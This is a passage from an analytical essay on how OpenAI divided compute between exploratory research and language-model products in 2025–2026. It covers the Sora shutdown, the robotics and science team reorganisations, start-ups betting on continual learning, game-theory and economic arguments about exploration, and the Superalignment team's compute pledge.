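Outsiders also can't tell whether Astra's success vindicates the bet on scaling transformers. When Stratechery's interviewer asked about Astra's size and architecture, Brockman said OpenAI was not discussing the internal details. Astra may be an ordinary transformer on a huge scale, or it may contain new ideas of the kind Tworek wanted to pursue. Its success reflects well on OpenAI's research management in either case.

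A fairer test would put an assistant to work in one organisation for six months, then compare it with a fresh copy of the same model that had only the assistant's notes. If the two did equally well on new work, and reading the notes took a reasonable amount of computing power, Brockman would be right that the location of memory is a detail. If a third assistant that had learned by updating its parameters did much better, and could still do everything it could in the first month, Tworek would have a strong case.

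### Core Automation and the other start-ups

Tworek is trying to make that case at his own company, Core Automation. The company says it is developing learning algorithms that go beyond pre-training and reinforcement learning, and architectures that scale better than transformers, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reported that he wants models that learn continuously and need 100 times less data. The long-term plans include "self-replicating factories" and terraforming planets.

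Core Automation's first goal is to become "the most automated AI lab in the world" by having agents do much of its research. This is close to OpenAI's aim of building an automated researcher, so Tworek and his former managers seem to agree on this point.

The company raised $100 million at a valuation of $1 billion, with Nvidia among its investors, and within weeks was reportedly aiming for a valuation of about $4 billion, according to The Decoder's *AI money keeps flowing as Deepseek plans record raise*. Axios found a regulatory filing for a round of up to $500 million and reported that the company had hired significant talent from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. As of May 2026, Sacra's *Core Automation* (2026) counted only the first $100 million as confirmed and found no commercial product or public way for developers to use the company's models. Reports on the company describe its aims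 and funding but no experimental results, so the only evidence for Tworek's approach so far is that investors and some good researchers believe in it.

Several other new companies are betting on similar ideas:

- Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million to build systems that learn from far less data, and may drop gradient descent altogether. It estimates that people need 100,000 to 1 million times less data than current models, The Decoder reported.
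- Adaption Labs, which Sara Hooker co-founded, raised $50 million. It wants models that adapt while answering, for example by choosing among small add-ons that the company has trained separately.
- Engram, the company that Jessy Lin co-founded with Dan Biderman, wants to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights, so that everyone has a model that is always training, according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*.
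- Oak Lab comes from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed. They want agents that learn from their own experience, and Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

Sutton's confidence rests on an algorithm called continual backprop, which keeps resetting a few little-used units in a network. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Sutton and colleagues showed that it helps a network keep learning new tasks, which ordinary networks gradually lose the ability to do. Remembering old tasks is a separate problem, which the paper did not show how to solve.

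The start-ups don't all side with Tworek. Hooker shares his doubts about scale and told Kahn that the current architecture is reaching saturation. But her methods leave the main model's weights unchanged, so she is closer to Brockman on where new learning should be stored, while Engram's founders want it stored in the weights.

Money will limit how well Core Automation can test Tworek's ideas. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million would rent about 5,700 Nvidia H100 chips for a year if the company spent nothing on staff. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If it had divided half of them evenly among 300 research projects, each would have had about 2,800, so Tworek may have more chips for his idea than an average project at OpenAI would get. But training GPT-4.5 probably used tens of thousands of chips at once. If continual learning needs experiments of that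 size, investors would learn little from a failure with 5,700 chips about whether Pachocki was right to turn Tworek down.

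## What happened to the other projects after February 2026

Tworek's idea now has to succeed or fail outside OpenAI. Other unusual projects stayed at the company, which closed, moved or broke up several of the best known over the next ten months.

If the ten employees were right about where OpenAI was heading, work outside language models should have kept shrinking after February 2026, including work that had no customers. If Chen was right that long-term research stays central, OpenAI might have closed products to save chips but should have kept the research behind them. Neither outcome would show whether executives had refused too many requests in 2025.

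The effects depend on what OpenAI ended. When it closes a product, customers lose a service and chips become available, but the researchers can continue their work. When it ends a research line, nobody at the company works on that question any more. When it disperses a team, its members may pursue the same subject under other managers, but without the leader who argued for their chips. Press coverage often blurs these differences. In *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI*, for example, The Next Web described both a consumer video app and a group that applied AI to science as "side quests", and wrote that OpenAI was shutting down exploratory projects.

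### Simo's instruction

Fidji Simo, then head of applications, told an all-hands meeting in March 2026 that OpenAI could not miss its moment "because we are distracted by side quests". The Wall Street Journal saw her remarks and reported them on 16 March, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelving Side Projects to Focus on Key Business*. She wanted the company to "nail productivity", above all for businesses, and called Anthropic's success with business customers a "wake-up call".

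The Journal's examples of what OpenAI had taken on in 2025 were all products: Sora, the Atlas web browser, a hardware device and shopping inside ChatGPT. Altman had compared that strategy to betting on a series of start-ups. Current and former workers told the newspaper that this approach had sometimes left the company without focus, while the Financial Times's sources had complained that it was pursuing too few research projects.

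Simo also said OpenAI was acting "as if it's a code red". But in his December memo, Altman had asked for a better everyday ChatGPT, while Simo wanted coding tools and business software. OpenAI soon cut back its consumer plans. On the day it announced Sora's closure, it also said ChatGPT would help people browse products instead of handling their purchases, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality*.

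### Closing Sora

OpenAI announced on 24 March that it would close Sora. The app shut down on 26 April, and the programming interface, which let other companies build on the model, was due to shut down on 24 September.

OpenAI seems to have decided quickly to discontinue Sora. About seven weeks earlier, within days of the Financial Times article, Simo had said on a podcast that Sora was "really nailing creation" and hinted that its video generation would come to ChatGPT (Heath, 2026, *Why OpenAI killed Sora*). Many Disney executives had less than an hour's notice, although Disney had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI as part of a deal over Sora. A source told Axios that no money changed hands (*OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*).

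Jin and Toonkel (2026) give the most detailed account in the Wall Street Journal article *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI’s Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT*. According to data they cite from the analytics firm Similarweb, Sora had roughly a million users worldwide soon after the app's launch in September 2025 and fewer than 500,000 in later months. A person familiar with the matter told them that Sora was losing about $1 million a day.

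Other estimates are much higher. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk, citing Forbes, puts the cost at $15 million a day at peak usage. It also cites an analyst at Cantor Fitzgerald, an investment bank, who estimated that a ten-second clip cost about $1.30 and took a total of 40 minutes of GPU time. That works out at $1.95 per chip-hour, which can be used to convert each daily cost into a number of chips. The table treats the $1 million loss as entirely computing cost and compares the results with OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025, which was equivalent to 1.7 million H100 chips.

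| Source of the estimate | Cost per day | Clips per day | Chips running all day | Share of OpenAI's chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Journal's source | $1 million | 770,000 | 21,000 | 1.3% |
| Sevilla and colleagues' $250 million for 2025, if all of it fell in the app's first three months | $2.7 million | 2.1 million | 58,000 | 3.4% |
| Forbes, at peak usage | $15 million | 11.5 million | 320,000 | 19% |

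The Forbes figure is hard to believe as a cost of making clips, because a million users would each have had to make 11 or 12 a day to reach it. The two lower figures suggest that running Sora took a few per cent of OpenAI's capacity at most. Even so, 21,000 chips is almost four times what Core Automation could rent for a year with its first $100 million. It is also seven or eight times what each research project would get if OpenAI divided half its chips evenly among 300 projects.

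No one has reported that the chips went to exploratory research. Jin and Toonkel wrote that OpenAI needed them for the coding and enterprise products that would run on its next model, code-named Spud. Heath also named Codex and the enterprise products. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company prioritized the uses of compute that drive "the most long-term economic value". A video app with falling usage fails both this test and Pachocki's separate scale test for research.

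The events described so far concern a product and reveal little about Chen's claim. But at about the same time, executives also cancelled a training run that the Sora researchers were about to start, after working out what it would cost, according to Jin and Toonkel. The new model was meant to generate video inside ChatGPT. Video models cost far more to train than language models because they have to process whole moving scenes. Although this run was also meant for a product, without it the team had no way to find out what a larger video model could do. The cancellation is the clearest case after February of executives refusing a large amount of compute to people who did not work on language models.

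The same article also contains evidence against the critics. OpenAI's researchers can see on an internal dashboard how the company allocates chips between groups, and some were surprised at how many Sora was getting, since it earned little and did nothing to improve the language models. The Sora team, however, reportedly felt neglected. Both groups may have been sincere, because a team that trains video models can have more chips than other teams and still too few for its next experiment.

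The article also complicates the claim that OpenAI was winding down work unrelated to language models throughout 2025. Whatever happened to smaller projects, the company expanded Sora, its most famous project outside language, that year. It gave Bill Peebles, who led Sora, a raise to keep him from joining Meta, then widened his responsibilities. He oversaw the training of a new video model and the creation of the Sora app.

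Some of the ten employees could presumably have used the dashboard to look up how many chips each group had, which would make their impressions better informed than ordinary office talk. Unfortunately, none of them gave the newspaper a number.

### The Sora researchers move to robots

OpenAI kept the Sora research team. A spokesperson told Axios that the team would continue its work on world simulation to advance robotics. World simulation means building models that predict how objects move and affect one another. A robot could use such a model to predict what would happen if it pushed a cup.

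This was a reasonable use of the team's skills. At the launch in 2025, OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* had already described the team's work as training models with better world simulation, so OpenAI had not invented the connection to soften the news. In spring 2026, Chen could point to a real example of what he had said in February, because OpenAI had closed a consumer app and moved its researchers to a problem with no product expected for years.

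OpenAI's robotics work grew over the summer. In about June, Altman announced OpenAI Robotics, which had come out of the world simulation programme led by Aditya Ramesh. That programme had also absorbed the Sora team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots*. OpenAI had already been spending on robots for more than a year. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网 reported in *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026) that about 100 people were working in three shifts at the company's San Francisco laboratory at the start of 2026 to collect robot training data, and that the company was still advertising robotics jobs with base salaries of up to $500,000 in September.

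In November OpenAI confirmed that it had disbanded its robotics team. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* that the researchers had joined the main research organisation under Chen, while the hardware and applied robotics staff had gone to Brockman's side of the company. The change was recent enough that OpenAI still had a booth reserved at a robotics conference in Austin that week, though Shao found the booth empty.

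OpenAI said it wanted to speed up robotics because its general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, had turned out to be able to control robots directly. At the start of the year, the company said, its researchers had assumed that the best way forward was to build on models such as Sora.

Independent evidence supports this. In September an OpenAI robotics employee connected Astra to a cheap robot arm with a set of brushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. In *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) judged the result after five attempts to be very good. A demonstration by an employee is weak evidence, but Nvidia also tested the model. In October it reported that Astra scored 74.8 per cent on the RoboLab-120 robotics benchmark, well ahead of a specialised robot-control model, according to 宋 (2026), in *OpenAI撤销机器人团队*. That score depended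 on a set-up that used Codex. Astra scored 66.3 per cent when it generated the robot's actions directly.

The order of events also fits OpenAI's explanation. Astra came out on 3 September, followed by the demonstrations and the benchmark, and then the reorganisation. If OpenAI had simply wanted to save money, it would probably not have been recruiting for the same team in September. However, Shao also pointed out that OpenAI was under pressure to cut costs after a reported operating loss of $10.9 billion in its latest quarter. Practitioners quoted by 宋 doubted that a general model could replace one designed for robots, and the robot maker Figure was planning to use up to 100,000 GPUs to train its own model.

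OpenAI changed the purpose of the Sora researchers' work twice in less than eight months. In March it stopped pursuing video for its own sake, and in November it gave up the assumption that video models were the best route to robots. Some world simulation research may well continue under Chen, where outsiders can't see how much compute it gets, but there is no longer a separate organisation whose plan depends on it.

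Of the later events, this one bears most directly on the February dispute, and each side got something right. The critics would have predicted that another line of work outside language models would lose its independence. OpenAI can answer that it is still working on how to build a useful robot, and that it changed its method because the main programme had produced a better one. 宋 sees this as part of OpenAI's habit of folding a separate project into the main one as soon as it believes that general models will soon do the same job. If that is the policy, each improvement in language models will make it harder for alternatives to survive, even if executives never consider revenue.

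OpenAI has made this choice before. In 2020, two years before it released ChatGPT, it closed its first robotics team. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder, later said that robot data was scarce and that other methods offered a faster route to artificial general intelligence. The company rebuilt the team about four years later, in 2024 according to Shao and in January 2025 according to The Decoder.

The robotics researchers may have gained from the merger. They work for the executive who ranks the projects, and if their experiments now run on Astra, they no longer need their own video model, which would take a lot of computing power. Anyone who still believes in the video approach would lose out, because they now have to persuade colleagues whose own models seem to have made it unnecessary.

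### OpenAI for Science

OpenAI broke up another team, OpenAI for Science, on 17 April. Kevin Weil, formerly the chief product officer, had announced the team the previous September. He left as the company was moving the team's staff to product, research and infrastructure teams, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Executive Kevin Weil Is Leaving the Company*. OpenAI also closed Prism, a workspace for scientists that it had launched in January, and moved the roughly ten people behind it to the Codex group.

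OpenAI for Science applied language models to science, despite a name that suggests exploratory research, so its fate is weak evidence about whether OpenAI deprives research outside language models of computing power. The company's work on science and mathematics evidently continued without the team. On the day Weil left, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a series of models for life scientists. By October, Altman was discussing in Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026) internal experiments on hard mathematical problems such as Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The result on the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture followed in December.

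Quartz (2026) reported that, according to a spokesperson, the aim was to fold the work into the groups that build the models, products and infrastructure. That can help, because a biologist who works alongside the people training the next model is more likely to influence it. But a specialist project that once had its own leader now has to compete for computing power with its new organisation's big bets, or depend on a manager's flexible pool.

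The same trade-off came up in August, when OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gave the argument for the split, that a central team can become a place where warnings get filed and forgotten. It also cited a Financial Times report that repeated reshuffles had frustrated staff. The reshuffles may harm exploratory work more than any single decision, because a three-year project can't easily survive a new manager every eight months.

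### Peebles's farewell

Peebles announced his exit on the same Friday as Weil. In an often-quoted line from his note, he wrote that "cultivating entropy is the only way for a research lab to thrive long-term", by which he meant variety. He contrasted it with the temptation to "mode collapse to the most important thing", a joke about generative models that start producing only a few kinds of output. OpenAI had just shut down his project, so the remark sounds like a rebuke.

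But the rest of the note, which Peters reproduces at length in *OpenAI's former Sora boss is leaving*, is warm. Peebles wrote that Altman "deeply understands this". He thanked Altman, Chen, Ramesh and Pachocki for an environment where his team could pursue ideas away from the company's main roadmap, and said Sora could not have happened anywhere else.

People are usually polite in public when they leave a job, so one should discount Peebles's thanks somewhat. But he named the two executives who rank the research projects and credited them with what the anonymous staff said was missing. He ran the largest known project outside language models, and he didn't mention anyone being refused chips.

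Peebles's experience was probably unusual, though. Altman personally wanted OpenAI to reshape popular culture, and he appeared in Sora videos. Few researchers with an unfamiliar idea get that kind of support from a chief executive. Peebles was also describing the years when OpenAI backed Sora. His note is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders supported some work off the main roadmap between 2023 and 2025, but they could have stopped by April 2026. His line about entropy may have been a tactful way of asking them to continue.

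Later departures provide less evidence about the dispute. Barret Zoph, who had returned to OpenAI from Thinking Machines at the start of the year, left again in June (Forlini, 2026, *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*). His departure makes the January returns a slightly weaker sign of confidence in the company, but he had been running enterprise sales, where a shortage of research compute would not have been his main concern.

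### ChatGPT loses its place at the front

In February, the Financial Times's sources said OpenAI was reorganising itself around ChatGPT, but within two months Codex had become central to the company. In Heath's *Inside OpenAI's super app plan* (2026), Codex's managers said that coding agents were becoming useful for far more than code, and that OpenAI planned to combine Codex, ChatGPT and the Atlas browser in a single desktop application. OpenAI's revenue was also shifting towards business customers. The Next Web reported that they brought in more than 40 per cent of it by April, and that the company expected them to match consumers by the end of the year.

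ChatGPT, which had supposedly crowded out research, was now making room for the Codex agent, but it would also be how most people first used that agent. The Codex managers wanted to bring the agent to ChatGPT's 900 million users without making them learn anything new.

Brockman defended these choices to Stratechery in September. He said "you've got to really prune" and pick areas that reinforce one another, because OpenAI was so short of compute and the technology was moving so fast. He gave the example of Sora, which he called amazing technology. He said that cancelling it had been painful, but that OpenAI could not give entertainment priority over other things.

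Brockman's rule of keeping only projects that fit together is hard to fault for products but less convincing for research. An executive can see how a coding agent helps a business product, because both already exist. An unfamiliar way of learning doesn't yet reinforce any other project, and if it replaced the transformer, it would make some of OpenAI's existing work obsolete. An executive who follows the rule will therefore tend to cut the projects that might have changed the plan. Brockman was talking about the company as a whole, though, and he didn't say whether he would apply the rule to small experiments.

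The interviewer then asked whether ChatGPT's success had been a distraction that used up GPUs and made OpenAI late to business customers. Brockman conceded that there was "some truth" to the view that an "agentic moment" had arrived and OpenAI was late to it, but he presented this as one of several views that people at the company hold. He also saw some truth in the opposite view, that having a billion users is an investment that will prove worthwhile as the models improve. He admitted that plain chat makes poor use of more intelligent models, since someone who uses ChatGPT as a search engine may not notice the difference.

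His concession gives some support to the critics' general worry, because a company busy with one success can be slow to see the next, but it doesn't support their specific complaint. Agents run on language models, and OpenAI had the research. By Pachocki's account, the product side had treated coding as secondary. OpenAI could therefore have been late to agents even if it had given exploratory researchers all the chips they asked for.

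The turn to coding also helps separate two claims that the February article combined. The first, that ChatGPT as a product was taking OpenAI's resources, was quite accurate during the winter of the code red but out of date by April. The second, that language models were taking resources from everything else, has remained more accurate. Codex runs on language models, the chips from Sora went to products built on them, and the robotics researchers joined the teams that train them.

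The public record probably exaggerates this trend, however, because reporters are more likely to cover the closure of a famous app than the start of a small research project. OpenAI could have started dozens of small projects since February without anyone outside the company knowing.

### Revenue as a goal

In December 2026 OpenAI told staff to treat revenue as their "North Star" because executives were worried about its growth before the planned stock market listing, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It's Not More Users* (Yildirim, 2026). Brockman's memo specified "time-discounted revenue", according to *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026). A year earlier, Chen had said that getting lost in driving up the bottom line was a trap.

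Discounting means that a dollar counts for less the later it arrives, and a higher discount rate reduces the value of long-term work more than that of short-term work. Suppose one project would bring in $10 billion in eight years and another $2 billion next year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the first is worth $4.7 billion today and the second $1.8 billion. At 30 per cent, the second is worth more, at $1.5 billion compared with $1.2 billion for the first.

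A more basic problem with such a goal is that nobody can forecast the revenue from exploratory research. In 2019, for example, Sutskever could not have estimated what reasoning models would earn. Brockman's memo may have little effect on exploratory projects if managers use it mainly to choose between products, but it would matter a great deal if Chen and Pachocki had to use it when they next review their spreadsheet.

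## Whether competition forces laboratories to narrow their research

Some former employees thought competition was narrowing OpenAI's research long before the revenue memo. One, quoted in the article The Irish Times carried, described a "crazy, cut-throat race" to have the best model every quarter. This person said the money at stake pushes a company to do what it already knows best. Another said OpenAI had less freedom to slow down because Google and Anthropic had stronger models at the time.

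If they are right, other executives in Chen's and Pachocki's jobs would have refused much the same requests.

### Why airliners look alike

Tworek developed the argument furthest, on the Unsupervised Learning podcast in January 2026. According to Stellar Moments' summary, he compared AI labs to the makers of commercial airliners, whose planes look alike because economic forces leave little room for other designs. Customers can change models at any time, so a lab needs the best model at the lowest price. If it tries something very different, it may lose customers in the meantime. Tworek saw no real solution, because nobody knows the value of untried ideas.

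The Decoder reported that he had told Core Memory that the major labs were all optimising the same transformer technology and that most users could not tell the best models apart. He thinks this is bad for research because a hundred people who think alike are worth little more than one.

But airliners also look alike because engineers tried many shapes and found that this one flies well and cheaply. The labs may have converged on language models for the same reason, which is roughly Pachocki's view. An airline can inspect a rival's plane, but labs keep their designs secret, so labs with similar products could be doing quite different research.

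### A game between two labs

Tworek compared the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. In the version below, a lab can explore (put most of its effort into unfamiliar methods) or exploit (improve the methods it has). The payoffs are invented, with Lab A's listed first.

| | Lab B explores | Lab B exploits |
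|---|---|---|
| **Lab A explores** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab A exploits** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Lab B explores, Lab A gets 3 by exploring too and 4 by exploiting, because it can take B's customers while B explores. If B exploits, A gets 0 by exploring and 2 by exploiting. Exploiting is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both labs therefore exploit and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had explored.

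The labs could agree to explore. A lab that broke the agreement would gain 1 point in the first year and lose 1 point in every later year if its rival retaliated, so patient labs might keep to it. But each would have to know what the other was working on.

The payoff of 0 is doubtful because it assumes that a lab has to devote nearly all its compute to exploration. A lab could instead use 5 per cent of its compute for unfamiliar methods and lose hardly any customers. Competition can explain why that share is small, but not why executives settle on 2 per cent rather than 6, or which researchers get the compute.

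Tworek's account of recent history also suggests that market forces alone do not determine how laboratories fare. He told Core Memory that Google caught up because OpenAI made mistakes and moved too slowly, and because Google made many good decisions.

### What a lasting lead is worth

The result changes if a discovery brings a long enough lead. Suppose a lab that explores alone has a 10 per cent chance of finding a much better method, and being ahead is worth 5 points a year. If both labs explore, they compete for the same discovery and each has a 5 per cent chance.

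A six-month lead adds only 0.25 to a lone explorer's expected payoff, far too little to make up for the lost customers. A four-year lead adds 2, which makes exploring and exploiting equally good. With a six-year lead, a lab whose rival exploits expects 3 from exploring and 2 from exploiting. If the rival explores, those payoffs rise to 4.5 and 4, so both labs should explore.

Tworek and Chen both believe that a lab can gain a long lead over its competitors. Tworek said OpenAI's early start in pre-training and large-scale reinforcement learning gave it advantages that kept growing, and compared them with early leads in chip manufacturing that some countries never closed. Chen values finding the next paradigm far more than a brief lead. He told Core Memory Podcast that the lab that finds it can shape how it develops.

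Chen had seen the alternative as a Wall Street trader. He said that after four or five years his firm was competing against exactly the same players, everyone was a little faster, and he doubted that the world had changed much. His description also fits two labs that collect 2 points each.

Reasoning models are a discouraging example of how long a lead lasts. The Chinese lab DeepSeek released one, R1, in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI released o1-preview. OpenAI probably kept some advantage in experience, but with the numbers above, a four-month lead in the model itself would not justify exploration.

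Chen also said OpenAI was not in the business of catching up with other labs on benchmarks. Minutes later, he said it had internal models performing at the level of Gemini 3 and would release them soon. His remarks suggest that an executive can believe in long-term research and still have to respond quickly to a competitor.

### March and Arrow

Two older works in economics and organisation theory help separate the effect of rivals from other causes. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), James March argued that organisations drift towards exploitation because its rewards are more certain and arrive sooner than those of exploration, which often benefits a different part of the organisation. A company that keeps adjusting to its latest results will therefore do well for a while but may eventually ruin itself.

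That drift could occur without competition from Google and Anthropic, because a project that needs four years to produce evidence would do badly in Chen and Pachocki's regular rankings.

March also found that competition can favour risk. When only first place counts and there are many rivals, an unusually good result matters more than a good average. Suppose every lab that follows the standard programme has an equal chance of producing the best model, while a lab with a risky programme has a 20 per cent chance of beating everyone and otherwise comes last. If there are three labs, one following the standard programme wins a third of the time, so that programme is the better choice. If there are ten, it wins a tenth of the time, and the risky programme is twice as likely to win.

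OpenAI's position is closer to the three-lab case, because it mainly watches Google and Anthropic, and second place is still worth a great deal of money. A start-up that can't match OpenAI at scaling has more reason to take risks, as the companies founded by former OpenAI researchers are doing.

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow argued that private firms spend too little on research because it is risky and because others can use the results without paying their full value. He expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research. Suppose a project costs $100 million and would earn the lab $60 million and each of four rivals $30 million. The project is worth $180 million in total, but the lab would lose $40 million on it, so refusing it would be the right business decision.

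Arrow also showed that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer does, because the invention replaces profits the monopolist already has. Suppose a new way of learning would earn $10 billion a year. A start-up would gain the whole amount, but a company already earning $8 billion from transformers would gain only $2 billion. This fits Tworek's difficulties rather well, but OpenAI is not a monopolist. In this example, it would risk losing the $8 billion if a rival could find the method first.

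### Do followers get the experiments free?

If Arrow's worry applies to AI, companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments. Denain and Wu write that these companies could avoid some experiments by reading papers, hearing rumours, studying how a leading model behaves or training on its answers. Sometimes knowing that something can be done is enough to make an experiment unnecessary.

Final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, so a follower that knew every result in advance could have avoided most of that spending. In practice, followers would save less because they still have to make the method work on their own chips and data.

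A follower that saves on experiments should spend a larger share on final training runs, but the evidence from Denain and Wu's three companies is mixed. MiniMax's share is clearly higher than OpenAI's only if its video models are included, and Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's. Anthropic gave separate evidence of copying when it said MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to use in training.

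### If users stay out of habit

Jenny Xiao, a former OpenAI researcher who is now a partner at the investment firm Leonis Capital, thinks people worry too much about who has the best model. She told the Financial Times that OpenAI was converting its technical lead into "platform lock-in". In her view, the company's advantage now lies in the habits of the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT, which competitors will find harder to overcome than a research lead.

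Her argument reassures investors, but it makes narrowing research harder to excuse. If users stay out of habit, OpenAI can fall behind for a while without losing them. Suppose that in the two-lab game, lock-in keeps most customers from leaving, so a lone explorer and its rival each get 2.5. Exploring then gets a lab 3 rather than 2.5 if the other lab explores, and 2.5 rather than 2 if the other lab exploits, so neither has any reason to exploit.

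Lock-in could also make a lab complacent, because it needs discoveries less if it can't lose its users. But Altman declared a code red while ChatGPT still had far more users than Gemini, which suggests he didn't expect habit to protect OpenAI. Lock-in is probably weaker in coding, where Anthropic won over many developers and Tworek thinks OpenAI lost market share through neglect. Xiao's view may hold for people who ask ChatGPT for recipes but not for the customers OpenAI spent most of 2026 pursuing.

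### The 20 per cent pledge

OpenAI tried to protect research on controlling highly capable AI from these pressures by pledging computing power to its Superalignment team. It set up the team in July 2023 under Sutskever and Jan Leike, and gave it four years to solve the problem. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) states the pledge in two ways. The opening gives 20 per cent of "the compute we've secured to date" to "this effort". A later passage spreads that computing power "over the next four years" and gives it to the problem as a whole, to which OpenAI expected many teams to contribute.

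These differences matter a great deal. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023. If that is close to what it had "secured" in July, the pledge could have meant any of these amounts in the first year:

| Reading of the pledge | Chips in the first year |
|---|---|
| 20 per cent every year for four years | 20,000 |
| 5 per cent a year for four years | 5,000 |
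| 1 or 2 per cent at first, most of it in the fourth year | 1,000 to 2,000 |

A source quoted by Kahn (2024) in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* gave these readings of the pledge and said that nobody ever told the team which was right. Even under the most generous reading, the team's share of OpenAI's compute would have shrunk, because the pledge covered only compute secured by July 2023. A constant 20,000 chips would have been about 5 per cent of OpenAI's total by the end of 2024 and little more than 1 per cent a year later.

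Kahn's half a dozen sources said executives gave the team far less than 20 per cent and routinely rejected its requests for "flex" compute, the extra chips that researchers could ask for between quarterly budgets. Bob McGrew, then a vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then the technology chief, was among those who made the decisions. The team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

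According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team had received about 1 to 2 per cent of OpenAI's compute, on its oldest hardware. That figure is compatible with the last reading in the table, in which most of the chips would arrive in the fourth year, but OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after ten months.

Leike resigned that month. He wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to Holmes in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research arm so that they would not be isolated. Holmes still thought critics had good reason to be sceptical.

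OpenAI later closed its AGI Readiness team as well. According to Piedmont Exedra, former employee Rosie Campbell testified in a 2026 trial that staff could look for other jobs at the company, but that she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted.

Leike's complaint sounds like Tworek's, but much of the evidence points to office politics. Five of Kahn's sources said the problems grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and then lost his influence. They said nobody else on the team had enough standing to win arguments over chips. One source disagreed, saying the problems had been there from the beginning. In either account, decisions inside OpenAI affected the team at least as much as competition from other companies did.

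OpenAI was also funding the early reasoning models in 2023. It faced the same rivals and chip shortage in both cases, yet it backed one long-term project and refused the other. The most likely differences are that the reasoning work was expected to produce a better model and had Pachocki's support. A better model is a commercial advantage, so competition may well have influenced the choice, but it did not make exploratory work impossible.

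The pledge was easy to evade because OpenAI never said what it would count or when. The longer version committed the compute to a problem rather than a team, so OpenAI could have included alignment work done elsewhere in the company. The team could not check whether OpenAI was keeping its promise, and outsiders had even less information.

### Meta and Google DeepMind

Meta's experience fits the airliner theory better. Its long-term research lab, FAIR, which Yann LeCun founded in 2013, lost influence as the company tried to catch up with OpenAI. In October 2025 Axios reported that Meta was cutting about 600 jobs from its AI division, including some at FAIR, while sparing the new group building its next large models. LeCun, who had long criticized the bet on language models, announced the following month that he was leaving to start his own company.

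Meta had plenty of advertising profit to pay for both kinds of work, so a lack of money can't explain the cuts. March's reasoning would have favoured a risky bet by a lab that was behind, but Meta chose to chase the leaders by doing the same kind of work they did.

Mark Zuckerberg told recruits that Meta's superintelligence lab would have "industry-leading levels of compute". Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned the equivalent of 2.3 million H100s at the end of 2025, and outside estimates from mid-2025 were that about half of its AI compute went to frontier work. That would be about 1.15 million, compared with OpenAI's 1.7 million. Meta was also renting chips and moving more of its own to the lab, but Epoch AI still thinks the lab probably had less compute than OpenAI.

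"Industry-leading" is even harder to check than 20 per cent, because it comes with no number or date. It also applies to the whole lab, so Meta could keep the promise without giving FAIR's long-term projects any extra chips.

Google DeepMind is the best counterexample to Tworek's argument, because it pursued exploratory research without losing the race for the best model. In 2025 it released AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of changes in DNA, and Genie 3, which generates virtual worlds that a user can explore. That same year, Google released Gemini 3, which led OpenAI to declare its code red.

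But Google could afford to do both because it has the profits from its search engine. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned the equivalent of roughly five million H100s at the end of 2025, more than any other company. About half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind's work probably uses slightly less than half. So DeepMind may not have had more chips than OpenAI, but its parent company did not depend on selling models to pay for them. The pressure Tworek describes may be strongest for labs like OpenAI that have to keep raising money.

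DeepMind faced some of that pressure too. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind was holding back some generative AI papers for six months so that competitors could not use them. Such delays are a practical answer to Arrow's problem, since a lab has more reason to fund research when it keeps the discoveries to itself. They also give outsiders less evidence of what the lab is exploring.

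Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, said on the company's podcast in December 2025 that about half of its effort went into scaling and half into innovation. Outsiders can't test this. "Effort" might mean researchers, chips or management attention, and an improvement to Gemini could count as innovation. Chen's claim of a "majority" has the same weakness. DeepMind's published work is better evidence that it explores than Hassabis's estimate, although it doesn't show how much compute the work received.

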